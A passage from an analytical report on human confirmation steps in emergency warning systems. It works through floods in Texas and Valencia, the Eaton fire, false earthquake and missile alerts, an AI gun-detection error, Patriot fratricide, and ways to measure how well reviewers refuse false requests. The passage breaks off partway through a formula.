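A faster CodeRED alert would have helped some people, but it is uncertain how many. CodeRED reached only those who had signed up, although Good Morning America reported that since 2021 the county had been able to use a federal system that reaches every phone in an area. Phones in the valley had also already received several federal alerts, the first three at 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03 (The Texas Tribune, 2025), but these were not enough. The firefighter had asked for a message telling people to "find higher ground or stay home". This was sensible advice for most of Hunt, but staying home could be fatal in a cabin beside the river.

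Camp Mystic's written flood plan was also a consent gate. It told campers to stay in their cabins and wait for instructions, and if none came, the default was to stay there. The committees found that after the 1:14 warning everyone still had ample time, until about 3 a.m., to walk the short distance to higher ground. The camp had a public address system, but nobody used it to order an evacuation. Some teenage counsellors led their girls out without permission, while others waited as the plan required. Twenty-eight people from the camp died.

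### Valencia, Spain

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the province of Valencia, many of them in towns along the Poyo ravine south of the city. The state weather agency had issued a red warning that morning. The region's emergency committee met at 17:00 under Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies. A text for the phone alert was ready at about 18:38. At 18:43 the river-basin authority reported by email that the ravine was carrying almost 1,700 cubic metres a second. The alert reached phones at 20:11, when water was already running through the streets of several towns.

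Those 93 minutes went on deciding whether to send the message, to whom, and in what words, rather than on detection or drafting. The committee already had a text, and five minutes later it had a flow reading that should have ended any doubt about the danger. Detection had failed earlier, since the basin authority had sent no email about the ravine for two and a half hours before 18:43.

The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, considers the alert late and its content wrong. It told people to avoid travelling in the province. Many victims were at home on the ground floor or had gone down to a garage to save their car, and they needed to be told to go upstairs. In her view, deaths were avoidable and the decision to warn belonged to the minister in charge of the emergency.

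Pradas's defence is that no protocol existed for using the phone alert and that the discussion about it was a technical one among specialists. The first point may well be true, and it would explain why the committee had to debate the area and the wording while the water rose, but it doesn't explain why nobody ended the debate. The second point concerns who had the authority to send the alert. If the specialists believed they were advising and the minister believed the specialists were deciding, the alert could be delayed indefinitely without anyone refusing to send it.

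In March 2025 the judge made Pradas and her former deputy, Emilio Argüeso, formal suspects in an investigation of negligent homicide and injury. An investigating judge's view is provisional, because the investigation is meant to establish whether anyone should stand trial. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, joined the committee only after the alert had gone out. He announced his resignation in November 2025.

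### The Eaton fire, Los Angeles County

The Eaton fire started in the hills above Altadena shortly after 6 p.m. on 7 January 2025, in winds strong enough to ground firefighting aircraft. Residents of the eastern side received evacuation orders from about 7:26 p.m. Residents west of Lake Avenue, which divides the town, received their first order at about 3:25 a.m., with no earlier warning to get ready. Nineteen people died in the fire, all but one in west Altadena.

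The county commissioned an independent review from the McChrystal Group, a consultancy, which published it in September 2025. According to the review, fire commanders judge which zones are in danger, the sheriff's department helps decide whether to evacuate them, and emergency-management staff write and send the alert. Shortly before midnight, fire staff in the field suggested evacuating the foothills further west, but no order was issued for more than three hours.

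Most of that delay came before anyone had a message to send. The suggestion went up to the command post, but no decision came back. Commanders were working in the dark, without aircraft to show them the fire's edge, while the fire threw embers far ahead of itself. The review found no single point of failure, but criticised outdated policies and unclear responsibilities for evacuation. The people who could see the fire could only advise, so a recommendation could get lost without anyone rejecting it.

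The firefighter in Kerr County at least got an answer. When somebody in the field recommends an evacuation, designers could require the command post to record a yes or a no within a fixed time, say ten minutes. If it records neither, the recommendation would go to a second named person.

### What an automatic alert would have changed

An automatic alert needs a measurement that can trigger it. The table takes the most plausible trigger in each case. The estimates are illustrative.

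| | Trigger | Earliest alert | Time gained | What the system could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr County | Flood stage at the Hunt gauge | 3:06 to 3:22 a.m. | 99 to 115 minutes before the CodeRED | Conditions upstream at the camp |
| Valencia | High flow in the Poyo ravine | 18:43 at the latest | At least 88 minutes | Which streets would flood, and how deeply |
| Eaton fire | First evacuation order in a neighbouring zone | 7:26 p.m. | About eight hours | Whether the wind would carry the fire west |

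The Kerr figures allow for a gauge that reports every fifteen minutes with a lag of six or seven minutes. An alert at that point would have given people in and below Hunt a useful warning. It would have done little for Camp Mystic, about five miles upstream, where a guard had already reported flooding shortly before three. There was no river gauge above Hunt on that fork, so an automatic system would have had no river measurements from upstream to act on.

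Kerrville, further downstream, had the most to gain from an earlier phone alert. At 3:33 a.m., Weather Service forecasters issued a "river flood warning" predicting moderate flooding there, but the alert system was not configured to send that type of warning to phones. The phone alert for that stretch came at 5:34, only 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage in the town. If the earlier warning had gone to phones, residents would have had 147 minutes.

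The choice of threshold would have mattered a great deal in Valencia. The flow in the ravine passed the basin authority's alert level of 150 cubic metres a second around midday, then fell below 30 by about four o'clock. A system set to that level would have alerted the towns around midday and might have cancelled the alert a few hours before the real flood. Some residents would then have treated the evening alert as a second false alarm. A higher threshold would have avoided this, but the warning would have come later.

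The cameras described earlier can find smoke, but fire has no equivalent of a river gauge to show which street the embers will reach next, so the rule in the table is cruder. In extreme wind, an evacuation order for one zone automatically triggers a warning to neighbouring zones to get ready. West Altadena did not receive even this kind of warning. The rule would often be wrong, since most fires don't reach every neighbouring zone, but a mistaken warning to pack a bag and wake the children does little harm.

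Sending warnings automatically also removes the chance to catch a mistake. Two days after the Eaton fire began, the same county sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to nearly ten million people.

These disasters show how much harm a slow approval step can do, but not how many bad alerts such steps have prevented. Nobody investigates in the same detail a night when a supervisor refused an alert and the river didn't flood. If Kerr County's supervisors had stopped ten needless evacuations for every useful message they delayed, the approval step might have been worth keeping. ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) reports that some local officials had been reluctant to "cry wolf". There had been few false alarms at Camp Mystic, at least, where the Texas committees report that only two flash flood warnings had covered the camp during its summer season between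 October 2007 and July 2025.

### Giving the duty officer the authority

The best evidence for delegated authority comes from the Kerr County flood. Two lead meteorologists were on duty at the Weather Service office that night, and they could send an alert to every phone in an area without asking anyone outside the office. The federal agency that runs the alert network does not approve or edit the messages. When the forecasters could not reach the county to ask about the river, they relied on radar and rain gauges and issued the flash flood emergency at 4:03. That was 19 minutes before the firefighter's request and almost an hour before the CodeRED.

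The same office had also decided in advance to label all its flash flood warnings at least one grade above the lowest, because the region floods so easily. Warnings of the lowest grade do not go to phones, so the decision meant that nobody had to judge at 1:14 a.m. whether this one was serious enough to wake people.

Letting the dispatchers send a CodeRED without a supervisor would have achieved much less, since by the sheriff's account it would have saved one minute. The dispatchers had too little time to use that authority, so a third person who was awake and not answering calls needed to have it. Kendall County, downstream, had such a person in its coordinator, who was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m. According to KSAT (2025), the county ordered people near the river to evacuate shortly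 before 8:06, about an hour before the water began to rise in the town of Comfort. The fire department sounded Comfort's new sirens at 10:52, seven minutes after the river had peaked there, although the sirens later received much of the credit.

Kerr County has since installed six sirens and appointed a new coordinator, Shorey Harmon. In *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, Satija and Grunau (2026) reported on 2 July that Harmon would decide when to sound them, that the rules for doing so were unfinished, and that the department's website listed no other employee. Authorised staff can set off the sirens from a phone, so no one has to walk to the control panel, but the warning still depends on one person being awake.

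Two weeks later, at 3 a.m. on 16 July, the National Weather Service issued a *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) for Hunt and Kerrville. The warning cited a report from emergency management on the ground. Forecasters had been unable to get such a report a year earlier. The county also sent four phone alerts of its own. At least two people died in that week's floods in the region, and crews rescued more than 500.

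The new arrangements deserve only part of the credit. The Texas Tribune (2026) explains that the storms built up over several days, with lulls that let forecasters watch the rivers rise. Officials had been attending briefings since the Sunday, and the previous year's deaths had made everyone quicker to act. The warnings still missed people. *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) describes a man near Comfort who checked the new public river website at midnight, found nothing alarming and went to bed. A neighbour's phone call woke him four hours later, after the river four miles upstream had risen 25 feet.

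### Letting a gauge sound the siren

Some local officials would remove the need for a person to activate the sirens. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Ingram, told Satija and Grunau that if somebody "has to push the button, I don't think it's any good". The sirens could sound automatically. The *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* from UGRA, the river authority that bought them, lists Weather Service emergencies, measured river levels or rainfall, and a manual command as possible triggers, but leaves authorisation to county protocols.

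The July 2026 flood offers slight evidence for keeping a person involved. Salinas (2026), in *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County*, reports that three of the six sirens sounded and that the other three stayed silent because their sites had only minor flooding. A gauge beside each siren could have allowed the same distinction. But when the sirens were installed, the county had nine river gauges, including one on each of the two forks, which together run for more than 40 miles. A single gauge controlling several sirens would probably have sounded some of them needlessly.

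A reasonable compromise is to have the siren sound automatically when the river reaches a set level, unless someone vetoes it within two minutes, as with the flood system's phone alert. In July 2025, a siren would then have sounded at Hunt soon after 3 a.m., even with the whole county leadership asleep. This approach needs gauges that report every minute or so, because with the old fifteen-minute readings the wait for data could be several times longer than the veto period. People also need other warnings, since the river authority tells residents not to count on hearing a siren indoors.

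### Writing the message beforehand

Agreeing on the wording in advance would have saved the most time in Valencia. A prepared alert for the ravine towns could have had blanks for the place and time, and one instruction that specialists had settled months earlier, to go upstairs and leave the car. The committee would still have had to decide whether to send the alert, but it would not have spent the evening deciding what to recommend. In Kerr County, two dispatchers might have had time between calls to choose a prepared alert instead of writing one.

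A prepared message may be wrong for the actual emergency. "Go upstairs" is good advice in a Spanish apartment block but not in a wooden cabin that the river may carry away. A designer should therefore write a separate text for each place and each kind of flood, and have people who live there read it. The flood system needs at least two texts: one telling residents of the riverside streets to walk uphill to the school, and one telling campers below the dam to leave the valley floor on foot. Neither should offer a choice like the one in the firefighter's request, because the reader cannot know which option applies.

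Prepared texts can still be specific. ABC News reports that Kerr County's 2026 alerts told residents along Quinlan Creek to move to higher ground, and that federal alerts often lack such local detail. A local message is therefore worth sending even after the Weather Service has alerted every phone in the county.

### Messages drafted by AI

A language model can write an evacuation message in seconds, in several languages, but this saves only the time people would have spent writing. In west Altadena there was no evacuation decision to write up, and in Valencia the text existed 93 minutes before anyone sent it. A faster draft would have changed little in either place unless it had also ended the disagreement about what the message should say, and officials should not leave that to a model during a flood.

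Kerr County is the more promising case. A model monitoring the radio could have drafted a message for Hunt and put it on the dispatcher's screen by the time the sergeant approved it. It could also have connected reports that people were too busy to piece together. The first call from Camp Mystic came at 3:57, but the group of officials leading the response did not text one another about the camp until 6:34, according to messages obtained by The Texas Tribune.

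There is still little evidence that such drafts help. Lim's small study of Climate RADAR measured how people responded to AI-written instructions, but not whether a hurried official would notice a wrong draft. A faithful summary of the firefighter's request would have instructed everyone in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home, but a draft meant to improve on the request might have kept only the wrong one of those two instructions.

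It is safer to have the model fill in the blanks of a text that people have already approved. The duty officer then has to check only the place and the time, which can't be written in advance, against a map showing which phones will receive the warning. This takes perhaps twenty seconds. The model should leave the location blank if the radio traffic doesn't make it clear, because a plausible guess could send the warning to the wrong side of the river.

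## When confirmation fails to stop a false alarm

Waiting minutes for a supervisor's approval is justified only if that step stops some bad alerts. In several well-documented false alarms, a person approved the alert, or even cancelled it, and the harm still followed. Another recent false alarm had no person in the chain, and it shows why some systems can't wait for human approval.

### An alert nobody could have checked in time

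At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had happened. The software had combined false readings from five stations into one event. Three came from the communications failure mentioned earlier, which affected the link between Reno and the processing centres. USGS traced the fourth to a broken seismometer and the fifth to local noise at an urban station. Such noise is common but rarely strong enough to matter. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station also played a part, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database.

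The software has safeguards against signals like these, but USGS admits they "proved insufficient". A rule that only counts agreeing stations would fail in this way, because it would treat the five stations as five independent confirmations when their signals had only three separate causes.

A ten-second human check would have used up the warning, assuming that delivery to phones takes another five seconds. An automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025) predicted that strong waves would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the message, Reno after 12 and South Lake Tahoe after 15. The delivery delay alone would have cut these times to about 2, 7 and 10 seconds. ShakeAlert (2024) lists even shorter times for a real earthquake nearby a year before, with about 2 seconds for Carson City, 6 for Reno and 8 for South Lake Tahoe, before any delivery delay.

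The reviewer would also have had little evidence. In the real earthquake, the final message used data from 31 stations, but it came 36.5 seconds after the rupture began. A reviewer who wanted to see whether more stations would join the first five would have had to wait until the shaking had passed.

A person can still help after such an alert by withdrawing it. Accounts differ on how long this took in December 2025. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports a cancellation several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports one after roughly an hour. In either case, most people who took cover had presumably stopped sheltering before the cancellation. The alert had reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, and a letter to USGS from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) describes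 confusion among emergency managers as well as the public.

### Prompts that ask "are you sure?"

A confirmation step did not prevent Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran a surprise drill as the night shift handed over to the day shift. The drill message began and ended with the word "exercise" but contained the line "this is not a drill". An officer at the alert terminal selected the live alert instead of the test. The software displayed a prompt to confirm the choice, and the officer clicked yes. At 8:07 a.m., people across the state received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with an instruction to take shelter.

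The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at first could not tell whether the officer had mistaken the drill for an attack or had pressed the wrong option. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concludes that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real". If so, the prompt could not have helped, because an officer who wrongly believes a missile is coming is as sure as one who is right. In the terms used earlier for comparing gates, d and m are both close to zero, so the question delays the alert by a second without separating true alerts from false ones.

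A useful confirmation prompt requires information that the operator would have only in a real emergency. The Hawaiian terminal could have required the name of the military officer who had reported the launch, or a code that the military gives out only with a real warning. It could also have shown plainly that the message was live, since the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) found that the prompt used the same words for tests and real alerts.

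At the time, the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. A second officer would probably have stopped this one, because the others on the shift had understood the call as a drill. A missile from North Korea would take roughly twenty minutes to arrive, so the state could have spared half a minute to ask one of them.

Even confirmation by a second person would not have prevented the false alarm in Los Angeles. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, county staff sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth fire, which threatened Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills. The warning went to nearly ten million people. Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) summarises a congressional report on the error. Staff had selected the right area, but its outline never reached the federal channel that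 carries alerts to phones. The software vendor, Genasys, believes a network disruption was to blame. Its program gave staff no warning that the outline was missing.

The operator's screen showed the intended message, while the federal channel held a different one. In its reply to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that it knew of nothing on the screen that looked wrong while staff drafted and sent the alert. Additional reviewers checking the same screen could therefore have approved the alert too.

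The missing outline also triggered a dangerous default that sent the alert to the whole county. The earlier question of how a system should treat silence applies to missing data too. Here, the software should have returned the message to the operator, who could have sent it again within a minute.

Genasys has since added a notice that appears when an alert is about to go county-wide. This addresses the same error but not a partial one, such as an outline that covers half the county. A stronger safeguard would read the area back from the federal channel after the upload and show the operator a map and an estimated number of phones. An operator who meant to warn three suburbs can tell that "This will reach 9,800,000 people" is wrong. The read-back is especially important because Genasys could not reproduce the fault, so nobody can be certain that the repair removed it.

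### A cancellation that did not reach the police

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a program that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it wrongly flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Staff quickly caught the error. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

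| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The boys have since sued. They say eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four of them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The police found no weapon.

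Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that a user who enlarged the picture on a phone could "overlook the cancellation text message", as quoted in The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. By the principal's account, the cancellation was discovered only after the police had cleared the grounds.

The principal had no part in deciding whether the alert was real. The district sends alerts to principals "for awareness purposes". But the Kenwood alert went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could still start a response to the picture of an apparent gun after the official response was cancelled. Some of the context was also lost each time people passed the report on. A police department representative had helped to cancel an alert from a computer program, but seventeen minutes later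 an officer from the same department arrived to deal with a suspicious person with a weapon.

Judging by past alerts, the Kenwood image was very unlikely to show a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it passed on to the schools over two years needed the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were errors. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the image a 90 per cent probability of showing a firearm. A principal who saw that figure would call the police, but would phone the safety office first if shown the record of past alerts instead.

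The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. All three would help, but a person could still act on outdated information. The lawsuit alleges that the principal passed on a screenshot, which wouldn't show later changes to the alert's status. A more reliable arrangement would give every alert a number and have the police dispatcher look up its status. If the dispatcher sends the cars first and checks while they are driving, the check doesn't delay the response to a real emergency. The officers would have learned about the cancellation on the way, before drawing their guns.

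### One minute to stop a missile

Cancellation cannot undo the firing of an interceptor. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16 as a target, and the F-16's pilot fired on the battery.

The board of inquiry report that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004 describes how the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading towards them. They checked for the coded signal by which friendly aircraft identify themselves and received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from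 the United States, so the crew lacked their headquarters' wider picture of the airspace.

The computer's rules for recognising such missiles covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The crew then judged the same track by the same missing signal. Their training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system, and the experiments on hurried reliance give little reason to recommend that combination. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the procedure had no instruction to use the rest of their minute to wait for better evidence.

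Waiting was dangerous, since a real missile could have killed the crew. How long they should have waited depends partly on how rare real missiles were. The US Defense Science Board's summary report on Patriot performance (2005) counts 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. For example, a system that misidentified one in a thousand of those flights as a missile would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. The batteries did defeat the ballistic missiles, so these figures don't justify switching the batteries off.

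The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. This would have done little to protect the Tornado crew without a working link to headquarters, because an operator with more authority would have seen the same screen and had the same reasons to fire.

### The missile-warning alarms of 1979 and 1980

American missile-warning officers had better ways to check, and more steps to complete before anyone could fire. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and resolved the alarm in about six minutes. The General Accounting Office, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), traced the false alarm to simulated attack data that had entered the live system by mistake.

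On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then many more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The numbers changed without any pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later. Engineers found that a 46-cent computer chip had failed. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages formatted as attack reports with zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

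The response went through a series of conferences, each with more senior members. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted these conferences in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

| Conference | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | Duty officers evaluate a sensor report | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers evaluate a report that might be an attack | 147 |
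| Threat assessment | Senior commanders join and may raise readiness | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president joins to decide on a response | 0 |

These responses were tiered, and retaliation, the top tier, required human consent. In November 1979 ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. All of these steps were reversible. They also gave more time for a decision, because crews already in their bombers could wait longer for better evidence and still take off before missiles landed.

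But the preparations were also risky, because Soviet commanders who detected them could have mistaken them for the start of an attack and raised their own readiness. American sensors might then have detected that response. Records in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks Put U.S. Forces on Alert in 1979-1980* (2020) include a complaint from Leonid Brezhnev to Jimmy Carter about the November alarm. They also show that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried about complacency because such alarms were not rare.

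The tiers contained the errors mainly because the officers had a second source. They could phone the people who ran the sensors, whose reports did not pass through the faulty computer, whereas the Patriot crew had only their own radar and a radio signal that never came. The relatively calm political background also helped, since a surprise mass attack seemed unlikely. The record covers only four threat assessments. All ended well, but at 95 per cent confidence that result is compatible with a chance of a bad outcome as high as one in two each time.

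Both causes could easily recur in a smaller system. The 1979 alarm and the Hawaiian one each began with an exercise that a live system or its operator treated as real. The flood system should therefore run its drills on a separate machine or mark every drill message so that the live software rejects it. The 1980 alarms suggest that the message a gauge sends to show it is working should look nothing like a flood report. If that message is "water level rise: 000", one corrupted digit can make it report a surge.

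### Giving a retraction its own deadline

When a false alert does get out, staff often cancel it long before they correct it.

| False alarm | Staff cancelled it | People learned that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | After 5 minutes | After 13 minutes on social media, 38 by phone alert |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | After 2 minutes 47 seconds | About 20 minutes later |
| Baltimore County, 2025 | After about 2 minutes | The principal, only after the police had searched the boys |

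Cancelling an alert usually stops it from reaching more phones but leaves the people who already have it uninformed. Hawaii's agency confirmed with the military at 8:10 that there was no missile, and cancelled the alert at 8:12. At 8:27 it decided that it needed to send a correction through the alert system. It phoned the federal emergency agency about this at 8:30 and sent the correction at 8:45. Next TV's *FCC* reports the finding that the state had no plan for correcting a false alarm. With a prepared text and permission to use it, the officer could have sent the correction at about 8:11. Ontario took even longer in 2020, sending a correction 108 minutes after a duty officer mistakenly announced an incident at a nuclear power station, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

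A retraction has a deadline of its own, and the subtraction used earlier for approvals gives it:

time to decide on a retraction = time until people do something they can't undo − noticing the error − sending the correction

Suppose the flood system has alerted the riverside streets based on a single gauge. Most residents leave home within 10 minutes, and a care home begins to move its patients after 30. A second gauge, which could reveal the error, reports after 25 minutes, and sending a message takes 2. The engineer therefore has 3 minutes (30 − 25 − 2) to decide whether to retract the alert before the care home begins moving patients. For the other residents, a retraction would arrive at least 17 minutes after most had left, so it could only tell them to go home again.

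The designer can improve both figures. A call to the farm upstream in the first five minutes would provide evidence before many residents had left. The system could tell care home staff to dress the patients and prepare the vehicles, but to wait for a second message, sent after the second gauge has reported, before moving anyone. In a real flood, staff would still have about an hour.

Withdrawing a true warning counts as a miss, so retractions need a threshold too. The flood system leaves the warning tier only when the chance of a surge falls below 1 per cent, and the same limit suits a retraction. In a storm, one gauge alarm means a 16 per cent chance of a surge. If the second gauge shows nothing, and it misses 5 per cent of surges, the chance falls to 0.95 per cent, which barely justifies a retraction. If it misses 10 per cent, the chance is 1.9 per cent and the warning should stay. The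 engineer should therefore check one more source, such as the roadside camera, before withdrawing the warning.

If the engineer doesn't answer within the three minutes, the warning should stand, because the average losses from keeping or retracting it are nearly equal and a wrong retraction may drown someone. The system can send a holding message: "We are checking the 3:10 a.m. flood alert. Keep to high ground until you hear from us." It doesn't need to be certain to send this, so it can do so without human confirmation as soon as the two gauges disagree. It also calls a second named person.

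The correction should go to every phone that received the alert, through the same channel. LAist describes the Los Angeles correction as just as loud and jarring as the original alert. A loud correction is unpleasant but right, since people who had put their phones away to pack would miss a silent one. It should also be worded as carefully as the original alert. Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) calls the mistaken message an evacuation "order" in one sentence and a "warning" in another, although an order means leave now and a warning means get ready.

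Every message should also state when staff issued it, so that a resident who receives the 3:10 flood alert at noon can at least see that it is old. For days after the Los Angeles error, phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. The congressional report released by Rep. Robert Garcia's office attributes duplicate and delayed alerts to technical problems such as network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers, although early explanations cited transmitters that had lost power. *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025) reports that staff could not stop these "echo" alerts. Los Angeles County has since added the date and time to its templates.

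Sending crews a retraction is not enough, because the harm in Baltimore came from people who were already acting on the alert. The flood system should request acknowledgment of the retraction from each pump crew and the officer at the road barrier, and a dispatcher should phone anyone who has not replied within two minutes. The system should also keep a list of everyone it alerted, including those who received the alert only for information.

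Even a dam release can be stopped partway. Suppose the engineer approves it ten minutes after the first high reading, and fifteen minutes later, when the gates are three-quarters open, the second gauge shows no surge. If the flow is proportional to the opening and the gates close as fast as they opened, closing them immediately limits the water lost to about 16 per cent of the planned release. If the engineer first spends ten minutes finding out who can order the closure, the loss is about 36 per cent. The order that allows the release should therefore also specify the reading that ends it and let the system start closing the gates without another approval.

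## Testing whether the confirmation step works

An operator who installs a real consent gate has to measure how often the engineers refuse false requests and how often they refuse true ones, first in trials and again once the gate is in service.

### What to record

Four quantities cover most of what an operator needs to know.

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Answers in time | Answers within the window, divided by all requests |
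| False requests refused | Refusals, divided by the false requests that somebody answered in time |
| True requests refused | Refusals, divided by the true requests that somebody answered in time |
| Time spent on the evidence | Seconds between opening the readings and answering, with a list of the sources opened |

The two refusal rates exclude unanswered requests, because if silence counted as a refusal, an engineer who answered none would appear to catch every false request.

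*Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviewed 198 studies and recommended reporting false alarms, missed detections, delay and recovery time, along with operators' workload and trust. The list omits the refusal rates, so an operator could publish every measure on it without revealing whether a person had ever rejected a false alarm.

Software can easily log how long a person spends on the evidence. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. When a battery drained too fast or visibility fell, an assistant program recommended a response. Nine pilots followed its recommendations, but only five of the ten previewed a plan before carrying it out. Among those the researchers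 could time, about seven and a half seconds passed between the preview and the action. The assistant did help, since all ten pilots responded to the battery fault with it and only two did without it. But the paper describes no deliberately wrong recommendations, so the logs can't show whether pilots would have caught one by previewing the plan.

If the engineer at the dam approves a request four seconds after it opens, they can't have read two gauges and a forecast. A slow approval is less conclusive, because the engineer may have spent the time finding a password, or may have seen a contradictory reading and discounted it.

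Once the gate is in service, the operator should review approvals as well as refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and requiring a documented reason for both agreeing and disagreeing. The operator can eventually tell from the river whether a release request was correct, but with a wildfire camera, someone has to check whether the smoke that staff dismissed came from a fire.

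### Two engineers with the same approval rate

As an illustration, suppose engineers A and B each answer 200 drill requests in time, 20 of which are false. Each approves 190, or 95 per cent.

| Engineer A | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 180 true requests | 180 | 0 |
| 20 false requests | 10 | 10 |

| Engineer B | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 180 true requests | 170 | 10 |
| 20 false requests | 20 | 0 |

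Engineer A stopped half the false releases and blocked none that the town needed, while Engineer B stopped no false releases and blocked ten needed ones. A was right 190 times and B 170 times, compared with 180 for a machine that approved everything. The approval rate alone can't distinguish the two engineers because it is the same for both, and it would be high for almost anyone because most of the requests were right.

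Twenty false requests are enough to show that A is better than B, but not to measure either one's refusal rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate on false requests is 27 to 73 per cent for A and 0 to 17 per cent for B. The intervals for the 180 true requests are much narrower, at 0 to 2 per cent for A and about 3 to 10 per cent for B. Measuring A's refusal rate on false requests to within ten percentage points would take about 100 of them, or eight years at one a month.

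Combining the results of several engineers is quicker but can hide a serious problem. If five engineers answer four false requests each and refuse ten in total, each may have refused two, or two engineers may have refused all four, one refused two, and the other two approved everything.

The two refusal rates also mix an engineer's ability to recognise a false request with a general willingness to refuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of people who check AI-assisted work, separates them with two formulas from signal detection theory. If F is the share of false requests refused and T the share of true ones refused,

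sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(F) − Φ⁻¹(T)

criterion = −½ [Φ⁻¹(F) + Φ⁻¹(T)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal-curve function used earlier for late answers. A sensitivity of zero means that the person refuses true and false requests equally often, and a higher criterion means that the person is more reluctant to refuse any request. Rates of 0 or 100 per cent would give infinite values, so the analyst adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this correction, Engineer A's sensitivity is 2.8 and B's is −0.4, but there are too few cases to distinguish B's from zero. The engineer assumed in the earlier calculations has a sensitivity of 1.9, and the people in the face-matching experiment had a sensitivity of about 0.3.

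Sensitivity is especially useful when the mix of requests in drills differs from the mix in service. A person who knows that false requests are rare should demand stronger evidence before refusing a request. True requests outnumber false ones by nine to one in this drill, but only by 2.3 to one in service if 30 per cent of live requests are false. A sensible engineer would therefore refuse more readily in service, which would raise the refusal rates for both true and false requests but should change sensitivity much less.

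### The Responsibility Quantification model

Drills measure how often a person is right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome comes from the person at all. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has none. The human share of the outcome is

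Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action are known. The human share is zero if the machine's output determines the final action, and one if the final action is independent of that output.

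When the machine gives a yes or a no and the person has the last word, the formula becomes

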